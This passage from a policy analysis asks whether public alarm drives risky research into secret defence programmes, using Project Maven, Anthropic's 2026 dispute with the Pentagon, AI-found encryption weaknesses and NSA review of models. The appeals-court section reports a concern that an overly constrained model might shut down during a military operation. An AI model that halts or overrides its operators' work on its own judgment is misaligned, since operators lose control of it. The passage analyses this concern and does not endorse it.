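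Lipsitch, now at Stanford, still wants tight controls, but he did not defend the policy's wording. He said in the English version of the *Science* report, quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive". Although he and Gronvall have disagreed about this research for years, both now fear that vague language will stop studies with almost no risk.

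These warnings are mostly that research on dangerous viruses will be lost, not that it will continue in secret. The ban could do both, but the more research it ends, the less is left to move to a defence laboratory such as Fort Detrick. A critic who predicts both needs to explain which projects will end and which will continue in secret.

### Routes abroad and into private money

Displacement is more likely now than after the earlier halts, because scientists could wait for those to end, but the new bans are permanent. A virologist who wants to continue a banned experiment might move to another country. American agencies cannot fund the virologist's work in China or any other country on the government's list. Elsewhere, the funding agency must first check that the laboratory meets American safety standards, and the seven bans still apply. But the United States cannot stop a foreign government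 from funding the banned work, and the policy can only encourage other countries to give it up.

The larger domestic gap is in privately funded research. A university that takes federal life-science grants must look for risky research among its privately funded projects and report it to its main federal funder every year. The government urges the university to stop such work but does not forbid it. A company with no federal grants does not have to report. The government "strongly" encourages it to follow similar procedures and warns that it may otherwise have trouble getting federal money later.

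The 2025 order asked for a strategy on privately funded research within 180 days, including a proposal for any new laws it needed. In July 2026 the policy stated that a working group would explore the matter, and that stopping all such research in the United States would require an act of Congress.

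## Military AI contracts from Project Maven to the Anthropic dispute

Private companies build nearly all of the most capable AI models. The armed forces have to buy the technology from them, so a company can attach conditions or refuse to sell. Google gave up a Pentagon project in 2018 after its staff objected. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop two limits on how the military could use its models. Both times the Pentagon turned to other suppliers.

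### Google's staff and the drone videos

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Engineers would train software to flag vehicles, people and other objects for analysts. American forces in the Middle East began using the software that December. Google supplied image-recognition tools as a subcontractor but did not announce its involvement.

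In March 2018 the news site Gizmodo revealed Google's part in Project Maven. More than 4,000 employees eventually signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise never to build "warfare technology". About a dozen resigned. Managers replied that the contract was worth only $9 million and covered no offensive uses, but leaked e-mails showed that Google's sales staff had hoped it would grow to $250 million a year.

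Google's engineers had more power than the students who protested at MIT and Stanford in 1969, because rival companies were competing to hire them. In June 2018 Google told its staff that it would not renew the Project Maven contract when it expired in March 2019. Days later Pichai published AI principles under which Google would not build weapons, or surveillance tools that broke international norms, but would still do other military work, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue. That autumn Google also dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles.

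### Maven without Google

Palantir, a data-analysis company that had worked for intelligence agencies for years, took over much of the work on Project Maven. Anduril, a new weapons maker, also joined, and Amazon and Microsoft later received subcontracts worth about $50 million. Google told staff that the next contractor could keep renting ordinary computing power from the company.

Maven grew from a video tool into a system that combines many kinds of intelligence on one map and helps officers choose targets. By early 2024, American officers were saying publicly that it had helped them find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. In May 2024, Palantir won a five-year contract to extend it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). The contract was worth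 up to $480 million, or $96 million a year, and that annual figure alone was more than ten times the total Google's managers had admitted to.

Maven has grown even faster since. In a March 2026 memo, the Pentagon promised it long-term funding as an official programme, according to a Reuters report relayed in iGuRu.gr's *Maven Smart System στο οπλοστάσιο των ΗΠΑ* (2026). By September more than 100,000 people were using it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

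In February 2025, less than seven years after adopting it, Google dropped its list of AI applications it would not build. Two of its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help governments protect national security. Google's staff had less power by then. In April 2024 the company had dismissed about 50 workers over protests against a cloud contract with Israel. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its platform for AI models, with Google's Gemini as the first model.

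Maven was eleven months old when Google's staff found out about it, so their protest did not create it. The protest did not noticeably delay it either, since Google worked until its contract ended and others were ready to take over. The Pentagon also ended up with a supplier less likely to object, Palantir, whose chief executive had publicly criticised Google for leaving. Google could perhaps have stayed and bargained for limits on targeting, but as a subcontractor with a $9 million deal and eager competitors, it would have had little leverage.

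Maven did not become noticeably more secret after Google left. Most of Google's staff had not known about the company's role before the leak, whereas officials now discuss Maven at public conferences. Part of the project moved in 2023 to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which has a classified budget, but this happened four years after Google's contract ended, and the protest probably did not cause the move.

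### What Anthropic refused

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the largely undisputed background. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial ones and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations. But they had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks people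 without a human decision. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services.

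Anthropic argued that its tests showed Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control. It also argued that surveillance law was not written with AI's abilities in mind. The second argument is strong because agencies can lawfully buy a great deal of data about Americans. A promise to obey the law would therefore still allow something close to what John Poindexter had planned in 2002.

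The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement (DW). Officials objected that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military could carry out. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits, an arrangement no commander would want to depend on. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

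At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said he had many other vendors to choose from. He gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's wording. If Amodei refused, Hegseth threatened either to label Anthropic a supply chain risk and shut it out of defence work, or to declare Claude essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and force the company to supply it without limits. The second threat suggests that the other vendors were weaker substitutes than he had implied.

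Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and about an hour later Hegseth announced the label. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Anthropic would have to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months to give the department time to move to "a better and more patriotic service".

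### OpenAI's deal for classified systems

Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its own models on classified systems. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company described the terms and claimed that they contained more safeguards than Anthropic's.

| | Anthropic's terms before the dispute | OpenAI's terms, by its own account |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | A usage policy with some banned uses | All lawful purposes |
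| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional surveillance of people in the United States or its citizens, including with bought data (added on 2 March) |
| Means of checking | None | OpenAI runs the model in the cloud with its own safety software, and its security-cleared staff take part |

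OpenAI's wording on weapons is weaker because it bars only what law or policy already bars. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not ban them, but requires tests, senior approval and an "appropriate" level of human judgement. OpenAI says its contract applies today's laws and policies even if the government later changes them, but the published passage gives a date only for that directive.

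OpenAI's technical safeguards look stronger than Anthropic's. A model that runs only in a data centre cannot steer a drone that has lost its connection, but it can still help choose targets. OpenAI can also update the software that checks for forbidden uses, though outsiders have only the company's description of how those checks work.

Many people deleted ChatGPT in response to the announcement, Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's American download chart, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that he had rushed the deal. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI published extra wording on surveillance that covered commercially acquired personal data. The Pentagon also confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services. OpenAI presented the new wording as a clarification of what both sides already believed, but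 the timing suggests that the criticism helped to produce it.

The Pentagon had alternatives to Anthropic besides OpenAI. By late February it had signed an agreement with Elon Musk's xAI and was close to one with Google, according to a New York Times report cited by Common Dreams. Employees of OpenAI and Google still filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, in their personal capacities. Retired military officers, former judges, technology trade groups and Catholic theologians also filed in support, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

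### Two labels and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged the designations in separate courts (Anthropic, 2026). Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation on 27 August, along with Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

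The 2010 law in Lin's case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin found that Anthropic did not fit this description because it had negotiated openly and offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a proper hearing.

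The appeals court applied a broader 2018 law, which gave it sole power to review such cases. Its definition covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion. The majority held that the law did not require a bad motive and that Anthropic's good intentions therefore did not matter. It said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

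The judges also assessed the technical risk differently. Lin noted that the Pentagon can test each version of a model before installing it, and that Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down afterwards. The appeals judges answered that the military will need new versions, and that Anthropic decides through training how each one behaves. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes them as calling it a "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation.

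Both points are correct, but the appeals court's reasoning would apply to any AI company, because they all shape their models by training. Judge Karen Henderson raised a similar problem in her dissent. She thought Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)), and she warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to choose between obeying and being designated a supply chain risk.

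Together the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them. Civilian agencies may use Claude, and defence contractors may use it for unrelated business. Lin had never required the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic, and her judgment left it free to choose another supplier by lawful means, as MeriTalk noted. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses".

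The rulings are compatible in law, but they conflict over why Hegseth acted. Lin attributed his actions to the company's public criticism, while the appeals court attributed them to its refusal of a contract term. Both explanations are probably partly right. The refusal is enough to explain why Anthropic lost its military business, but the public quarrel better explains why Hegseth also tried to stop contractors from using Claude for non-military work, and why Michael e-mailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, that they were "very close here".

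On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court was likely to agree because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in late November.

### What the refusals changed

Anthropic's refusal set off the 2026 dispute. Amodei added to public alarm about military AI with a long essay in January, but no protest or new law forced the company to withdraw. The case is therefore weaker evidence than Maven of what happens when outsiders object, but good evidence of how the state responds when a supplier refuses.

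In both cases the Pentagon replaced the company that refused, and neither refusal drove a line of civilian research into secrecy. Google went on publishing research on image recognition, and Anthropic went on selling Claude to the public. Claude had been on classified networks long before the dispute.

OpenAI's deal comes closest to displacement, because it brought one more company's models into classified systems. OpenAI said it had earlier held back from classified work because its safeguards were not ready. It also said it hoped the deal would ease the dispute between the Pentagon and the AI companies, so Anthropic's refusal may have made the deal happen sooner. But the deal put existing models to a new use, and the Pentagon was already signing up other suppliers.

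Since nearly all the work continued, the refusals raised the total risk if the new suppliers were even slightly less careful. That worry is reasonable for Maven, because Palantir was more willing than Google to work on targeting. The comparison is less clear for the classified AI contracts, because OpenAI accepted looser rules on weapons but kept more ways of checking. The surveillance clause of 2 March may be stricter than Anthropic's old one, which covered only "mass" surveillance. If so, Anthropic's refusal and the public reaction to OpenAI's deal changed the terms.

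The 2026 refusal also caused more disruption than Google's had. In early March the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and trade associations told the court that contractors were having to re-engineer products they sold to the government. The full cost to taxpayers is unclear. Anthropic feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, which would make most companies hesitate to insist on a limit. In 2018 Google had lost only one small contract and chosen not to bid for a large one. The threat of a label may therefore do more than the refusal itself to loosen the next supplier's terms.

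The government remained interested in Anthropic's technology. By mid-April, while government lawyers were defending the label in court, news outlets reported that the NSA, a Pentagon agency, had begun using Mythos, the company's newest model.

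## The encryption weaknesses AI found in 2026 and the NSA's review of models

In the summer of 2026, a few months after the NSA began using Anthropic's Mythos, AI companies reportedly began telling the agency that their models were getting unexpectedly good at the mathematics behind encryption. They later paused some of this research, reportedly at the agency's request, and the public heard about it only around the start of December. This order of events is mostly evidence against the view that public alarm pushes research into secrecy, although several of the dates come from anonymous sources.

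### What the companies found

In a joint statement published on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Both had been testing unreleased models. The weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics, so a software patch cannot remove them, and people have to switch to a different kind of encryption.

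Post-quantum cryptography already exists as a replacement for RSA and the elliptic-curve methods that most websites rely on. Engineers designed it to withstand quantum computers, which could in theory break those older methods. NIST has published post-quantum standards based on different mathematics, and the two companies said their findings did not affect those standards.

The companies did not name the algorithms, describe their methods or give exact dates for the discoveries. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, gave a hint after a briefing. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces his post, which urged people to replace anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves. But he might have given the same advice if only one were weak, since quantum computers threaten both.

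A weakness in a cipher may not make an attack practical, because even a method a million times faster than earlier ones might need more computing power than anyone owns. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could if they used enough computing power.

### The private talks

VandeHei says the talks began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian office that tests AI models, that they were making much faster progress than expected. The Trump administration then asked them to pause this work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the results and use them to break encryption. VandeHei doesn't identify any of his sources, and he was unsure whether every company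 had complied.

*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story, also cites two anonymous sources who said that all three companies had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times story, which adds that the agency wanted any further research left to a small team that worked closely with it. According to the same story, the NSA made its request weeks before rumours of a broken cipher began to spread online.

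| 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | Companies and government begin private talks | No named source |
| October | Anthropic pauses its cryptography research | One anonymous source |
| November | Google's cryptography research nearly stops | Anonymous sources |
| Late November | Rumours spread that AI can break encryption | Public record |
| 2 December | Government agencies announce that companies have disclosed weaknesses | Official statements |
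| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm the findings | The companies' own statement |

The companies have confirmed on the record that they reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when", but not that the NSA asked them to stop. OpenAI's Sam Altman came close to confirming this in a podcast on 6 December, when he called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how such work was done and who saw the results.

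Two days later, the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The agency said it was helping the companies defend themselves against foreign spies, who were targeting their models, research and staff. This broad denial does not rule out the reported request, because an agency could ask three companies to stop one kind of research and still believe it was not slowing technology in general.

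### Model reviews and the Super Intelligence Force

VandeHei's article also makes a larger claim on thinner evidence. He writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compares this to a secret regulatory regime, though he approves of it. He does not name the models, describe the tests or explain what happens to a company that refuses, and he admits it is unclear why officials keep the reviews quiet.

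The claim is plausible because the NSA has more experience of breaking codes than any other American agency and has run a centre for AI security since 2023. But "rejected" could mean anything from a formal order to an official's advice that a company wait. Until somebody publishes a document or speaks on the record, the reviews are weaker evidence about government secrecy than the e-mails that showed where Total Information Awareness went.

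In October 2026 the administration set up a Super Intelligence Force, named after its preferred term for advanced AI. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who oversees the NSA and the other intelligence agencies. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden role "almost certainly" influenced the choice of Clayton, but this is his inference. The appointment, which is public, gave an intelligence official a leading role in AI policy before most people had heard of the encryption findings.

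### A week of warnings

Speculation was already widespread in late November, including a rumour that AI was close to settling P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answer they can quickly check. A practical method for solving such problems would break most encryption. On 30 November Anthropic announced that its unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on some of the newer, post-quantum encryption. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers called the attack impractical. The companies later said that this research was unrelated to the weaknesses they had reported privately.

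On 2 December the government issued two statements that seemed to disagree. In one, the NSA told the owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography at once, writing that the recent discoveries, alongside quantum computing, presented "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". In the other, the NSA, the White House cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly found no "immediate and widespread threat". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) noted that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two.

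The statements can both be true. The NSA also pointed out that adversaries are collecting encrypted messages now to read later. A flaw that nobody can exploit this year is still serious for a military secret that must be kept for twenty years, but it poses little risk to someone paying a bill online. The agencies did not explain this clearly, and they named no algorithm, so outside experts could not explain it either. The headline *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026) attributed to the agency a claim it had not made. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to change over quickly.

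Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged before the details were known, while shares in cybersecurity companies soared. Bitcoin owners had reason to worry because they authorise payments with signatures based on elliptic curves. The joint statement of 5 December did not settle whether elliptic curves were affected. According to The Rupture Brief, Bitcoin's price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 that day and lost the gain by mid-afternoon. A US official told Caputo and colleagues that people did not need to hoard food.

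The alarm also had useful effects. Eight large technology companies, including Apple and Microsoft, publicly backed the switch to post-quantum encryption. Google and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, sped up their own switch. Anthropic and OpenAI said they would switch their systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

### Whether alarm caused the secrecy

If the anonymous sources are right, Anthropic stopped its research in October, more than a month before the public grew alarmed about these findings, so that alarm cannot have caused the pause. The companies themselves say they reported the weaknesses privately before the government announced them. They are withholding the exact dates of discovery, which would make the order of events clearer.

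Officials were alarmed, and VandeHei writes that the news "spooked" the NSA. But this was a state agency's private reaction to what the models could do, and it did not depend on protests or a newspaper campaign. The NSA had reacted similarly to academic cryptographers in the 1970s, when hardly anyone outside the government feared their research.

A believer in the displacement claim could answer that years of public alarm about dangerous AI, fed partly by many warnings from the companies themselves, had already led officials to see AI models as a security matter. The civilian office that the companies told about their progress is some evidence for this, since it began as the AI Safety Institute in 2023, when worry about AI was widespread. Companies also test their models for dangerous abilities before release partly because people have demanded it. With less public alarm, Anthropic and OpenAI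 might have found the weaknesses later, or told the government later.

This probably explains some of the NSA's speed in getting involved, but not why it got involved. The agency's main jobs are breaking codes and protecting American ones, so it would have wanted to know about a weakness in widely used encryption even if nobody had ever worried about AI. It would also have had the same reasons to keep the details from Moscow and Beijing. Washington was already worried about codes because of quantum computers. In June President Trump had signed an executive order to speed up the move to post-quantum encryption, and when the NSA announced new measures for government systems that autumn, it presented them as a defence against quantum computers.

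The reports so far describe work that has been halted but not yet displaced, since little of it seems to have resumed anywhere. That could change. Reuters' sources said the NSA was considering requiring people in the AI industry to hold security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography, and giving itself a first look at any significant finding. It had shown its proposals to the companies, but Reuters could not establish whether they would be binding or who would enforce them. If they took effect, research that companies had begun for their own purposes would continue under the control of an intelligence agency. The government's fear, rather than the public's, would have caused that transfer into a defence channel.

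Public alarm seems to have led to more disclosure. Reporters revealed the pauses in the days after the rumours peaked, and Anthropic and OpenAI issued their joint statement partly to calm people. Without the alarm, officials might still have announced the weaknesses on the same day, since the NSA was already preparing its warning, but they would have had less reason to explain themselves afterwards.

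### For and against keeping quiet

Security researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker first and publish the details once there is a fix. The case for quiet disclosure is stronger here because banks, hospitals and power companies have to find and replace every use of the old encryption, which can take years. Publishing the method at the start would help attackers much more than defenders, so the companies and the NSA are probably right on this point.

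Keeping the existence of a weakness secret is harder to defend. Defenders can use the extra time only if they know they need to hurry. If the talks did begin in the summer, engineers outside a small circle spent months planning for quantum computers that may be many years away, while the government knew of a second and perhaps more urgent reason to switch. A short warning that named no algorithm, like the one in December, would have given little away. Officials may have feared a panic, and the fall in bitcoin suggests they had some reason to, but the rumours caused one anyway.

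Stopping the research is different from hiding the results. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, argued that week that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their joint statement and added that cryptographic systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them. That argument would be odd if the companies had stopped their own attempts at the government's request. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, objected to the NSA's proposals on similar grounds, telling Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

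One of Reuters' sources said that by early December the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the pause had used up about two-thirds of the American lead. This is only a rough guide, because a country's lead in breaking a particular cipher may differ from its general lead in AI. The NSA could also reply that spies cannot steal a discovery nobody has made, but the risk of theft is mainly a reason to guard the research better. It is a weak reason to stop the research if a Chinese laboratory could make the same discovery by the spring.

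The other objection is that outsiders cannot check how the NSA uses its influence. If the agency saw new weaknesses first, it could exploit them before anyone else could repair them. Its role in Dual_EC_DRBG gives outsiders good reason to doubt that it would hold back. One of Reuters' sources added that some foreign cryptographers at American companies might lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

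The reported model reviews raise the same worry on a larger scale, because an official who can secretly hold back a model could use that power in a dispute like the Pentagon's with Anthropic. No one has reported that this happened, but if it did, only the officials and the company would know.

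## What the cases have in common and where they differ

None of the eight cases provides good evidence that public alarm stopped open research that then reappeared in a defence programme. In several, though, a state hid work it already had or got the same work from someone else. Nuclear and biological weapons each have two rows in the table because countries reacted differently.

| Case | State programme before the alarm? | Did people, money or projects move? | More secret afterwards? | Likely course without the alarm | Total work | Mechanism |
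|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet nuclear tests | Yes | Same laboratories, now testing underground | Partly | As many tests, more of them in the air | More tests, far less fallout | Some concealment |
| Swedish bomb research | Yes | No | Yes, under a milder name | Perhaps an approved bomb programme | Fell, then ended | Concealment |
| US germ weapons | Yes | Mostly out of weapons work | No, apart from a small CIA stock | A slower decline | Fell sharply | None of the four |
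| Soviet germ weapons | Yes | No | Yes | Much the same | Rose sharply | Concealment, mainly because of the treaty |
| MIT and Stanford | Yes | Yes | No | The same weapons | Little change | Replacement |
| Cryptography | Yes | No research moved | Yes, in the NSA's methods | A smaller covert programme | Open research grew | Concealment |
| Total Information Awareness | Yes | Yes, at least two projects | Yes | Several more years at DARPA | Fell | Concealment |
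| Gain-of-function research | Yes, in biodefence | No known transfer | No new home found | Open work on federal grants | Fell during the halts | None found |
| Military AI contracts | Yes | Contracts went to other firms | Little change | The same work with the first supplier | Rose | Replacement |
| AI and encryption, 2026 | Yes | Not so far | Companies withheld details | The NSA would probably have stepped in anyway | Fell | None yet |

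### Who ran the work and who wanted it

In every case, a state programme existed before the alarm. Britain in the 1930s comes closest to an exception, because a journalist's claim about German germ tests led officials to study the subject, but nobody had stopped any research there. The idea that protest creates a secret programme where none existed therefore has very little support.

Finding no displacement in the eight cases is weaker evidence against it than it sounds, because defence or intelligence agencies already ran or funded the work in most of them. Only two cases involve a halt to civilian research: gain-of-function experiments, and the AI companies' work on encryption in 2026. The encryption pause is a few months old, and the government's fear led to it rather than the public's. The evidence against displacement therefore rests mostly on the gain-of-function case.

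The outcome seems to depend on what people were alarmed about. When they objected to the state's conduct, such as testing bombs or searching private records, officials usually looked for a quieter way to carry on. American germ weapons are the main exception. When people objected to civilian science, most of the scientists waited or lost the work. People who warn about displacement usually have civilian science in mind, but their two best examples, Total Information Awareness and the NSA's covert weakening of encryption, are about government surveillance.

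Work also continued more often where a rule allowed some of it. The 1963 treaty allowed underground tests, Sweden's parliament allowed protection research, and the law that closed Total Information Awareness allowed tools for foreign intelligence. Officials used each of these exceptions. The 2014 pause on gain-of-function research also had an exemption, but NIH used it to let projects resume in the open, so an exemption doesn't have to lead to secrecy.

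It is hard to tell how much the exemptions mattered, because agencies influential enough to get them might have continued the work some other way.

In every case that fits the claim even loosely, some part of the state badly wanted the work. This reasoning becomes circular if paying for the work is taken as proof of wanting it, so it is safer to look for evidence of the motive from before the protest. The Navy had prioritised submarine missiles since the 1950s, and intelligence agencies were already paying for data-mining research before the outcry over Total Information Awareness. In Sweden, the bomb work ended soon after the commander-in-chief stopped asking for the weapons.

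When no agency was keen to fund the research, it usually stopped, as happened to the Navy's study of tooth decay and the work on a "privacy appliance". Military interest was not always enough to sustain the work either, since the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the option of germ weapons and were overruled.

### The break-even rule on real figures

Three cases have figures barely good enough to apply the break-even rule. The table leaves out any new secret work prompted by the alarm, which nobody has measured.

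| Case | Share of the stopped work that continued (d) | How risky it had to become, relative to before (h) | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's classified research | 40% to 100% | From 2.5 times down to any increase at all | Whether the military bought the rest elsewhere |
| Total Information Awareness | 13% to 47% | From 7.7 times down to 2.1 times | Which projects moved, and for how long |
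| Swedish bomb design | Unknown, but below 72% | More than 1.4 times | How much "protection research" was really design |

The 13 per cent figure accounts for how long the projects continued. The two projects that reporters traced made up 26 per cent of the work that Congress stopped, but the second was apparently losing its funding by February 2006, about two and a half years later. If DARPA would have run both for five years, only about half of their work took place, which reduces the 26 per cent to 13.

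The relative risk is even harder to estimate. For Stanford's engineers, h was probably close to 1, so their move added little or no danger. A Swedish bomb design posed little threat without plutonium. For Total Information Awareness, h could plausibly be below 1, because the law barred agencies from using the surviving tools on Americans at home, or well above 2, because the projects lost their published budgets and perhaps their privacy safeguards. Of the three cases, this is the one where closure is most likely to have raised the total risk.

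For dangerous viruses the range is wider still, from slightly above 1 to the thousands.

### Stem-cell research after 2001

Case histories depend on which files survive and who is willing to talk. A better way to measure displacement is to count how much research came back across a whole field that a policy had restricted. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) did this for human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Many Americans objected to the research on moral grounds because scientists destroyed embryos to obtain the cells.

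In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still use private or state money for new lines, but anyone who also had federal grants needed a physically separate laboratory for that work.

Furman and colleagues took 16 early papers on these cells and counted the later papers that cited them, year by year, in the United States and abroad. They did the same for 51 early papers on RNA interference, a method of switching genes off. American scientists had pioneered both fields in 1998, but the government had put no limits on RNA interference. If American work fell behind foreign work in stem cells but not in RNA interference, the policy was probably the reason.

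American stem-cell research was 51 per cent below the expected level in 2001, 59 per cent below in 2002 and 2003, and an average of 29 per cent below from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically significant. So roughly half of the lost work came back within a few years, though some of the recovery may have been federally funded work on the approved cell lines.

The 25 leading research universities recovered almost completely, while other American institutions recovered only partly. Harvard, for example, set up a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had received about $50 million from donors by 2006. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell behind only in 2001.

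Determined scientists with money and contacts did get round the restriction, as opponents of bans argue, but they did it by turning to donors and foreign partners, and they went on publishing. The study could not have detected classified work, because it counted published papers. Armies also have little obvious use for embryonic stem cells, so the case is weaker evidence of how defence ministries respond to a ban than of how scientists do.

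The drop also began before the policy could have had much effect. Furman and colleagues attribute the 2001 drop to uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration put stem-cell grant applications on hold, but they accept that other causes are possible. If they are right, doubt about future funding did almost as much damage as the policy.

The Pentagon's retreat from university science after 1969 is a closer test because the military did have a use for some of that research. Any displacement seems to have been temporary.

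### What secrecy orders did to invention

Economists have also used patent secrecy orders, like the one George Davida received in 1978 for his encryption device, to measure what happens when a government makes knowledge secret. Officials issue these orders because of their own worries, so this evidence doesn't show whether public alarm leads to secrecy.

During the Second World War the US Patent Office issued more than 11,000 secrecy orders, covering about one in 25 applications, and lifted nearly all of them at the end of November 1945. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, compared firms that received many orders with firms that received few. He estimated that making all of a firm's wartime applications in a field secret, rather than almost none, reduced its chance of patenting in that field in 1946–50 by 27 percentage points. The fall was 40 points for firms without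 a government research contract, and there was no clear fall for firms with one.

This fits the pattern in the eight cases. Firms with a state customer stayed in the field when it became secret, and the others tended to leave. Some of those others may have kept inventing without applying for patents. Gross thinks they probably did less research, because the effect was stronger for small firms, although large firms would have found it easier to rely on trade secrets.

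Peacetime secrecy orders also seem to slow other inventors. De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, identified 2,542 patents, filed between 1982 and 2000, that had been under such orders. They could not count citations to an invention while it was secret, so they studied the earlier patents that the secret inventions had built on. They compared 1,313 of these with 3,176 similar patents whose successors had stayed public. While an order was in force, about 40 per cent fewer new inventions followed from the earlier patents, and the loss continued after officials lifted the order. They found a similar fall among firms outside the defence industry. The count omits inventions that are still secret, so the true loss may be smaller.

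If the same is true of dangerous research, secrecy slows it, which is a reason to expect a lower h. But secrecy would also slow the vaccines, repairs and safety methods that others might have built on the same results.

### Abandoned technologies with no known secret successor

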